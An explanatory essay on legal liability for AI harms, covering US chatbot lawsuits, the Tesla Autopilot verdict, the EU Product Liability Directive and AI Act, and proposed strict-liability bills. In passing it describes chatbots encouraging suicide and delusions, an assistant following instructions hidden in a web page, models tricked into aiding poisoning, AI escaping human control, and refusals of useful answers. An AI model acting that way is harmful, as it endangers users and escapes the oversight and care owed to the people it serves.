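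Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. By then there was no reported ruling in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective or whether misuse is a defence. Because the cases are coordinated, the first such ruling could affect a dozen or more families at once. An appeal would go to the state appeals court for the San Francisco area, whose published decisions bind trial courts throughout California.

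### The states' suits

State governments have also brought claims. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long passages of text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide and delusions, and dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

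A claim about false assurances depends less on foreseeing a particular injury, because the states have to show that what OpenAI told people was untrue or misleading and need not prove how one conversation led to one death. Florida had already gone further in June with a suit that, according to Rinkerman, includes strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, along with negligence and deceptive practices. A Florida court may therefore have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product before the California courts do.

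### *Benavides v. Tesla* and the inattentive driver

None of the coordinated chatbot cases had reached a jury by December 2026, but a federal jury in Miami has already decided a case about predictable misuse of another automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

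Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator and admitted that he should have been watching the road. Tesla had warned drivers to pay attention, both in the manual and on the car's display. The company also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

The plaintiffs replied that drivers become inattentive when a car does most of the driving, and that Tesla knew it. Tesla stated in the manual that Autopilot was for motorways and similar roads, but let drivers use it elsewhere. The car checked drivers' attention mainly by detecting pressure on the steering wheel. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other makers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better. The plaintiffs also argued that the name Autopilot and public claims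 by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to help him if he made a mistake.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but let the design and warning claims proceed. On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable on both. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Bloom denied Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

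The jury thought McGee was more to blame than Tesla, but his carelessness did not excuse Tesla, which should have designed for it. A developer whose users trust a confident answer without checking it is in a similar position, particularly if its advertising encourages that trust. The developer's on-screen warning would resemble Tesla's instruction to keep watching the road.

The comparison is limited because a car is certainly a product, and the government had warned Tesla about this type of misuse two years before the crash. The developer in the cleaning-products example received no official warning that dialect could suppress its safety advice. The user did nothing as obviously dangerous as taking their eyes off the road at 60 miles per hour, so a jury would probably assign them much less of the fault.

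Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who did not share McGee's fault. A user who sues over their own injury is in a worse position because their own fault counts against their claim. If a jury valued the asthma attack at $1 million and divided the fault in the same proportions, the user would receive $330,000 in California. A 2023 Florida law generally bars claims by people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries, so the user would receive nothing there.

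## European product liability: defects without fault and undiscoverable risks

American courts are still deciding whether an AI model is a product, but *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles the question in the European Union by treating software as a product. Under the directive, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if nobody was careless. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

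An injured person does not have to show that the developer could have foreseen the failure. Foreseeability still matters to the defence, because the developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The 1985 directive still covers older products, so a model released in November 2026 initially falls under the old rules. If the developer later modifies it substantially, even through a software update, the modified version counts as newly supplied. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and changes or increases the danger.

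### Software is a product, but information is not

According to recital 13 of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), AI systems are products, whether people download them or use them over the internet, and their developers are manufacturers. The Directive's recitals are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret its articles. The Directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a supermarket that builds a meal planner on such software can be liable for the software's defects.

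Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had reached a similar result in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

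In the cleaning-products example, the developer would compare its assistant's answer to that column. The user would reply that software, not a journalist, generated the answer, and that recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The user has the better argument, because an assistant does little except produce text, and legislators who named AI systems as products presumably meant to cover what those systems normally do. No court has yet ruled on this.

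### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect rather than what the particular user expected. The American consumer-expectations test is similar, but the word "entitled" in Article 7 could make a difference. If chatbots gave dangerous advice so often that people stopped expecting anything better, people might still be entitled to expect safer advice.

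The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions, the needs of its intended users and its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as misuse resulting from a lapse of concentration or from the way children behave. Asking an assistant about cleaning is ordinary use, even when the question is written in dialect. On-screen disclaimers give the developer little protection because, according to recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

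Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. Recital 32 adds that if a product can acquire surprising new behaviour because its maker built it that way, the maker should still have to pay for any resulting harm. This is close to Abungu's argument that developers are responsible for their models' unpredictability. But the recital is about products that change after release, while many models change only when the developer updates them. If the assistant mishandled dialect from the first day, it did not develop that behaviour later. A recital also cannot remove a defence that the articles provide.

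The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. Someone could therefore have a claim if a chatbot made their manic episode worse. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning sales agent could not claim under it.

### The cleaning-products claim under the Directive

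Suppose the user lives in Ireland, the developer released the model in January 2027, and Ireland had by then written the Directive into national law. The user must prove that the assistant was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken.

The user can start with the chat log and hospital records. If these make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the results of tests in dialect and complaints about similar answers. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The developer can ask for evidence too, such as the user's other conversations about cleaning.

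The new disclosure rules could change a lot in member states where courts have traditionally given claimants little access to a company's documents, but national rules will differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to create new documents from existing information. Finland's draft does not, and it rules out fines for companies that refuse to comply.

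Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence that it should have disclosed.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The presumption about disclosure won't help much against a developer that never tested its assistant in dialect, because the developer has no results to disclose. The user could instead argue that advice to make a toxic gas is an obvious malfunction. Recital 46's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

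Once the user establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Advice to mix the wrong cleaning products typically leads to the user breathing toxic gas, so causation should be easy to establish unless the developer can show, for example, that the user had already decided to mix them.

Article 10 also helps claimants when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant does not have to explain how the model works. The presumption will probably matter most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of certainty. An Irish claimant already has to show only that the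 claim is more likely true than not, which may be much the same as "likely".

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot rely on its terms of use, because Article 15 of the Directive prevents a contract from limiting an injured person's rights. It also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a third party. If a stranger planted the advice in a web page and the assistant was defective because it followed hidden instructions, the developer owes the user full compensation but can try to recover the money from the stranger. The court can reduce the award if the user was careless, for instance by ignoring a strong smell. National law determines how to calculate the damages for the asthma attack.

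### The development-risk defence

Under Article 11, the developer is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. According to recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, and the developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. This standard is the same for small companies and large laboratories, and it is stricter than constructive knowledge in negligence, which depends on what a competent developer would have known.

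The word "accessible" comes from a 1997 case in which the European Commission sued the United Kingdom over its version of the defence. The Court of Justice held that knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went on sale. An adviser to the court gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer might have had no realistic chance of finding. AI researchers usually publish in English and online, so a developer will rarely be able to argue that published research was inaccessible. A rival's unpublished test results would probably not count as accessible.

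The new Directive also lets a court consider what people learned after release, while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A product stays under that control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. Suppose the developer releases its model in January, researchers publish a paper on the weakness in March, and the user is injured in June. The developer could have updated the model in April, so the March paper should count.

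The developer might argue that it can choose the earlier date because Article 11 refers to the time of release "or" the period of control. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which supports the user. The user's reading also makes more sense, since a company that can repair a product remotely has little reason to ignore what researchers learn after release.

Article 11 also normally lets manufacturers escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect results from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided the cause is within their control. If an update in May made the assistant worse at handling dialect, the developer could not escape liability by showing that the January version was safe, but it could still argue that nobody could have discovered the new weakness.

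### Is a failure on one odd message undiscoverable?

Suppose researchers had reported that mixing languages can defeat a model's safety training, but nobody had reported that combining dialect, old units and symbols makes the model omit a cleaning warning. The developer would argue that the defect is the specific weakness to that combination, and that nobody knew about it.

A 1999 Dutch decision gives this argument some support. A patient had caught HIV from donated blood. The risk of HIV in blood was well known, but the donor's infection was too recent for any test to detect. The Amsterdam court found the blood defective but accepted the development-risk defence.

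The user would reply that the general kind of failure was known, and would cite *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which an English court ruled for patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood was infectious, but for much of the period they couldn't screen for it. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so a producer that keeps supplying a product after a risk is known has to pay for the resulting injuries, even if it can't tell which units are dangerous. Germany's highest civil court had reasoned similarly in 1995 about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack.

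No test could have found the virus in the donated blood in the Dutch case, but the developer could have found the model's failure by typing the message, which favours the user. From one bad answer, the developer would also have learned of a weakness in every copy of the model, whereas testing one bag of blood does not show whether the next is infected.

Article 11 does not mention cost either. Negligence law might not require an expensive search, but the expense does not make a defect undiscoverable. If each test question costs one cent to write and check, covering every set of three oddities from the earlier list of 20 would take 3.4 million questions and cost about $34,000. Covering every set of ten would take about 554 million questions and cost $5.5 million.

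However, if a defect counts as discoverable whenever someone could have typed the message that exposes it, the defence for undiscoverable defects will almost never apply to a model. Legislators seem to have intended it to apply to software, since they restricted another defence for software in the same article but not this one. A better test would be whether available knowledge would have led an expert to look for failures of this kind. This test still differs from negligence, because the court would assume the best expertise in the field and the developer would bear the burden of proof.

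Under this test, the user should win if dialect alone weakens the warnings, because published research had already given experts a reason to test unusual language. The developer has a better chance if the failure requires all three oddities, especially if researchers had tested only harmful requests. But the user can avoid much of this argument by describing the defect as a missing check on dangerous answers. Article 7 defines a defect as a lack of safety, whatever its technical cause, and people already knew that assistants sometimes recommended mixing bleach with vinegar.

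The defence would be most useful for a kind of failure that nobody had described. For example, a developer might have escaped liability if its assistant had followed instructions hidden in a web page before anyone had published the idea of prompt injection. The general observation that AI does unexpected things should not be enough to defeat the defence, because an expert could not tell from it where to look.

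### Misuse and robustness in the AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, sets safety rules for AI but does not give injured people a right to compensation. It can still affect a claim under the Directive, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect.

Article 3(13) of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of such misuse. This definition, like the Directive, concerns how people use a system, not how it fails. Someone who writes to a public assistant in dialect is not misusing it under either law.

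The two laws may differ on deliberate misuse. Recital 46 of the Directive limits one category of foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", while the Act's definition does not mention lawfulness. Lying to an assistant to get a recipe for toxic gas is predictable but may not be lawful. The Act could require the developer of a high-risk system to prepare for such lies, while a neighbour injured by the gas might struggle to prove a defect under the Directive.

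Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. They must also resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, for example with inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article therefore covers strange inputs, both innocent and hostile, though developers can argue about what is "appropriate" or "possible".

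These duties do not apply yet. Enforcement of the Act and new transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

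Even then, Article 15 probably won't help the user in the cleaning-products example, because answering household questions is not on the list of high-risk uses. A developer would have to meet the robustness standard for a model that screens job applicants, but not for a public assistant that gives advice about bleach.

The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue AI companies for carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

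### Which member states have acted

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Three had finished when Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) reviewed their progress in September:

| Progress by September 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
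| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. The German government had already sent its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, to the Bundestag after the upper house decided in January to comment on it.

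Claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older laws, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and claimants may be able to seek compensation from the state.

The Directive is meant to make the rules the same in every member state, but it lets states limit the development-risk defence. They can keep existing limits if they notify the Commission by 9 December. They can also introduce new limits for specific kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could try to use such a limit to remove the defence for AI assistants.

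Finland's draft excludes the defence, as Finnish law already does. If Finland adopts it, the user could win there even if nobody could have discovered the weakness. Luxembourg also excluded the defence under the 1985 directive but had not published a draft of its new law by September. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and Germany's bill keeps an existing exception for genetically engineered products, according to Lanphear and colleagues. Neither exception would affect an AI assistant. Freeman and colleagues list Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden among the other states that have chosen to keep the defence.

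Finland and Sweden have also removed the word "excessive" from the rule on claimants who face excessive difficulties of proof. That would make the presumption easier to get, but the Directive does not expressly allow states to change this rule, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether they may.

### The separate English regime

The United Kingdom has left the EU, and product liability in Great Britain still depends on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains that the Act implements the 1985 directive, so it also imposes liability without fault. But the Act covers physical products, according to Pinsent Masons. A user in London who reached the assistant through a website would probably have to sue in negligence, while someone injured by a robot running the same model could use the Act. Northern Ireland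 has to implement the new EU Directive by 9 December, as CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes, so a user in Belfast could eventually have a stronger claim than one in London.

The British development-risk defence is also worded differently. It protects a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect, which sounds more like negligence than the European test of the most advanced knowledge. The Commission sued over this wording and lost in 1997 because it had not shown that British courts would apply the defence more generously than the 1985 directive allowed. The court in the hepatitis C case four years later did not apply it generously.

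The Law Commission, the public body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call the Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. Freshfields reports that the Commission is considering whether the development-risk defence needs to change for technology that developers can update repeatedly.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* page sets out provisional proposals published on 8 October 2026. AI systems would count as products however people receive them, and courts could presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. The existing defences would remain, with changes to suit digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament in late 2027.

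## Liability without proof that the failure was foreseeable

American law has two older rules, one for negligence and one for defective products, that resemble the European presumption of a defect after an obvious malfunction. Under both, the accident can serve as evidence, so the user in the cleaning-products example might win without explaining why the assistant failed or proving that anyone could have foreseen it.

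### A falling barrel and an unexplained airbag

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the window of Boadle's warehouse and hit Byrne as he walked past. Byrne could not find out what had happened upstairs. The English court let the jury infer carelessness anyway, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

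Under the rule, a plaintiff doesn't have to identify the careless act, but must still show that the accident was of a kind that usually results from negligence, that the negligence was probably the defendant's, and that the accident caused the injury. An older American version requires the defendant to have had "exclusive control" of whatever caused the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks this version would be of little use against AI developers, because control does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A newer version requires only that such accidents ordinarily result from negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant.

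Section 3 of the Restatement's volume on product liability contains a similar rule, called the malfunction doctrine. A jury may infer that a product was defective, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. The plaintiff does not have to propose a safer design. But the defect must have existed when the seller supplied the product, and the plaintiff must still prove proximate cause and damage.

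*Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), decided by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, shows how narrow the malfunction doctrine can be. Millentine Coates was driving a 14-year-old Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands when, she said, the airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. Her expert found old fault codes in the computer that controlled the airbags and suggested taking it apart, but nobody did. The court held that she could not use the doctrine because the computer was still available for inspection. It added that she would have lost anyway because, after earlier owners, an engine replacement, wiring repairs and another collision, nothing showed that the defect dated from the original sale.

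Other courts have applied the doctrine to products that still existed, though usually without much discussion. Toyota was sued over injuries to Ida St. John, an 83-year-old whose Camry allegedly accelerated by itself. According to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp*, the federal court held that under Georgia law a plaintiff need not identify one precise defect if the evidence shows a malfunction and the product cannot record its failures. Claims Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013) reports that the judge let the design and warning claims go to trial but dismissed the negligence claim.

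If a court accepts that the assistant is a product, the user with asthma has an advantage over Coates. A model does not wear out, and the developer can establish which version gave the answer, so there should be little doubt that the model had the weakness when the developer supplied it. But the developer probably still has the model, so a court that followed *Coates* could tell the user to have an expert test it first. That seems fair if the developer provides access. If the developer has deleted that version, the model is as unavailable as a car that burned in the crash. If the expert can reproduce the bad answer but can't say what inside the network causes it, the user is in much the same position as the plaintiff in the Toyota case.

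### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine for negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes applying a version of the malfunction doctrine in negligence cases, where it would also cover models that courts do not treat as products. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way and caused an injury, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

The proposal would change the burden of production, the duty to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in one's favour. A plaintiff who fails to meet this burden loses before the jury considers the case. The malfunction would be enough to meet it on the question of breach. The jury could then find the developer negligent, but would not have to, and the developer could present evidence of its testing and safeguards. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless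 it proved that it had probably been careful.

The doctrine depends on inferring the developer's fault from the failure itself. Ramakrishnan reasons that if a model actively encourages a user to commit suicide, the developer probably either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a highly significant risk of such behaviour, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. Plaintiffs could often prove this given enough time and money, but they may struggle to find an expert. Many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them, and some may still own shares. Independent testers depend on the same companies for access to the models.

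One argument against allowing liability without proof of foreseeability is that plaintiffs may stop looking for the internal documents and decisions that ordinary negligence suits bring to light. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Plaintiffs would also still have a reason to look, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages. Several early suits against OpenAI support this, because they include detailed allegations that the company rushed its safety tests.

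The word "malfunction" needs a definition, and Ramakrishnan offers two that courts could use separately or together:

- **Human wrongdoing.** The model behaves much as a human agent might, in a way that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort.
- **Safety expectations.** The model violates a clear or concrete expectation of safety held by its user or by third parties.

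Both definitions cover a chatbot that persuades a deluded user to kill a relative. In the cleaning-products example, the user would have to rely on the safety-expectations definition, because a person who carelessly recommended a toxic mixture would not normally have committed a crime or an intentional tort. That definition should cover the case, since people clearly expect household advice not to poison them.

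Neither definition makes every harmful answer a malfunction. Ramakrishnan contrasts a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information with one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. The patient may die in both cases, but only the invented information suggests carelessness.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that the current Restatement's definition of a malfunction penalises AI developers for adding safety features. It defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate in response to particular physical triggers, so an airbag that follows that specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. But an AI developer typically gives a safety feature a goal, such as "filter harmful content", so any harmful content that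 gets through is a departure from what the developer intended, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax". He would ask instead whether the feature performed more dangerously than consumers expected, given adequate warnings. His view may carry weight because he is leading the civil liability for AI project at the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements.

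### An egregious answer to a one-in-a-billion prompt

A barrel that falls from a window suggests carelessness because careful warehouse owners almost never drop barrels. But even a careful developer will see some terrible answers if its system handles billions of conversations a year. Ramakrishnan's inference requires a "highly significant" risk of the behaviour, and one bad answer to an extraordinary message does not establish that risk.

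The rarity of the message does not settle the matter, though. Consider a hypothetical market with five equally popular assistants, each from a different developer, one of whom is careless. On ordinary cleaning questions, the careless developer's assistant recommends a toxic mixture 100 times as often as each of the others, so it produces 100 of every 104 such recommendations. A jury that knew only that a user had received one could be about 96 per cent sure that the assistant's developer was careless.

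Suppose the message combines dialect, old units and symbols, and that reasonable testing would rarely have revealed the problem. The careless developer's assistant fails on such messages five times for every four failures by each of the others. The careless developer then accounts for five of every 21 failures, or 24 per cent, so a jury that inferred carelessness from the answer alone would usually be wrong.

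Messages of this kind are equally rare for all five developers, so their rarity doesn't affect how strongly a failure suggests carelessness. That depends on how much reasonable care would have reduced the failures. If careful developers check their assistants' answers for dangerous mixtures, and the check works however the user phrases the question, a bad answer suggests carelessness even when the prompt was one in a billion. If the check would have missed the answer too, the answer is weak evidence of carelessness.

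The inference is usually stronger when a failure lasts for months. A chatbot that confirms a user's delusions in hundreds of messages has shown a persistent tendency, and its developer had many chances to detect it. The inference is weaker when someone spent days tricking the model into helping with a poisoning, although that help might count as a malfunction under both of Ramakrishnan's definitions.

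The developer could explain all this to the jury, but jurors who have just read a shocking answer may give little weight to the billions of safe ones. Judges could reduce that danger by allowing the inference only when the plaintiff offers some reason to think that ordinary care would have prevented the answer. Evidence that the assistant also fails on simpler messages in dialect would be enough. Plaintiffs would have to show more than Ramakrishnan proposes, but in most cases an expert could get the evidence by trying a few dozen variations of the message.

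### Weil's argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil would make developers of advanced AI liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. The law already does this for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people are careful. Someone who blasts with dynamite pays for injuries from flying rubble, and someone who keeps a tiger pays if it bites a neighbour. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that building powerful systems that nobody fully understands belongs in the same category.

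Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts examine too few of the defendant's choices. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have made the journey at all. Similarly, a court may ask whether a developer carried out the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it was reasonable to release a poorly understood model. If the best available safeguards are inadequate, a developer can follow the industry's best practice and still impose a serious risk on everyone else. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas negligence mostly rewards them for using established ones.

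Foreseeability still matters because, by Weil's account, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for foreseeable harms that arise from what makes it dangerous. The developer in the cleaning-products example would say that experts compare advanced AI to dynamite because it might help someone build a weapon or escape human control, not because it might give bad cleaning advice. The user would reply that the danger lies in releasing a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, and that this caused the injury. They would again be arguing about how generally to describe the risk.

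### The model bills of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a bill that state legislatures could adopt. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare the development and release of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous, but would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm. An AI model must have caused at least one of the following:

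- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

The bill covers a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations in a training run and that develops, maintains or controls a "frontier" model. Such a model can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause harm on the listed scale. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously, "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". The bill would not make deployers or users liable, though other laws would still apply to them.

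The ten injuries a year in the earlier cleaning-products calculation are far below these thresholds. However, deaths and injuries can count towards them over any 12 months and across all of a developer's models, even if they have different causes. A company whose chatbots had caused 100 separate deaths in a year, some by poisoning and others by suicide, could therefore be strictly liable. The family of the third victim would not know whether the law covered them until 97 more people had died, though the bill allows six years to sue.

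If a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, the bill makes it strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any version of the model within five years. This seems more lenient than the treatment of developers that keep their models on their own servers, who are liable even for catastrophes that nobody could have foreseen. One reason for the difference is that a developer cannot control what strangers do with a downloaded model. But the general rule covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model, and the bill does not specify whether the clause on weights limits that rule or adds to it.

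The Institute's companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would do more for the user with asthma. It would make frontier models products under state law and require no minimum amount of harm. It would apply to harmful answers "without regard to whether the specific output was foreseen by any person", which would rule out the narrowest defence, that nobody could have predicted this answer to this message.

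The user would still have to prove a defect, which depends partly on foreseeability. Courts would consider whether the developer had safeguards that matched the model's foreseeable risks, and whether independent testers had enough time and access to find "foreseeable failure modes". They could also draw conclusions against the developer if it failed to produce test records that the bill required it to keep for six years. The dispute would therefore be about whether the kind of failure was foreseeable rather than the particular answer, as it already is in most of the accident cases in this field.

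The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, if its system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. This would apply only if neither the user nor a business that modified the system had intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. For example, a person giving cleaning advice who received a barely legible message would ask what it meant, and it would be careless to guess and recommend a toxic mixture. The strangeness of the input would therefore give the developer little protection. But if a careful human would have misunderstood the message in the same way, the developer would have a complete defence, even to an ordinary negligence claim.

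The technology industry group TechNet opposed the bill. Writing for the group, Gilrein (2026) objected that no established human standard of care exists for everything a general-purpose model can do. That objection is reasonable for tasks no human performs, but it is weaker for cleaning advice, which people have long given each other. In March 2026, a committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to BillTrack50.

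### Benefits, refusals and vague boundaries

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that one of its students becomes a successful hacker. Courts would not normally make a human teacher pay for the student's crimes, and Ramakrishnan thinks it would be implausible to make the developer pay merely because its model taught well.

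The same problem affects individual answers. Suppose information about the safe dose of a common medicine is worth $1 to the person who asks. The developer earns one cent per answer, but a few people misuse the information, so each answer causes two cents of harm on average. Under strict liability, the developer loses an average of one cent per answer and has a reason to refuse, although the answer does far more good than harm. Under negligence, it can answer without paying for the harm as long as it takes reasonable precautions.

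Weil replies that developers can charge more, since a user who values the answer at $1 should be willing to pay another cent or two. If AI also benefits people who don't pay for it, he argues, the government can subsidise it directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. He adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

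The reply about prices works for paying customers but not for the hundreds of millions of people who use free assistants. Ramakrishnan's answer on subsidies is also persuasive. A general subsidy makes the company richer, but it still loses money on each answer about medicines. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and no government is likely to design a separate one for every useful kind of answer.

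Applying strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities could limit these problems, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could define them. A model that can attack a power grid on its own might qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated or simple software should. Courts would have to compare risks with benefits to draw the line, which they already do openly in negligence cases. They would also have to overcome existing doctrine, since the American Restatement excludes activities in common use, and courts have generally refused to treat selling dangerous things, such as guns, as abnormally dangerous. A legislature could change those rules. The Institute's catastrophic-harm bill avoids much of the vagueness by using counts of deaths, injuries and dollars, but it excludes most people whom AI hurts.

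Bankruptcy creates another difficulty for strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule could give it one, because the safer choice might save it from liability altogether.

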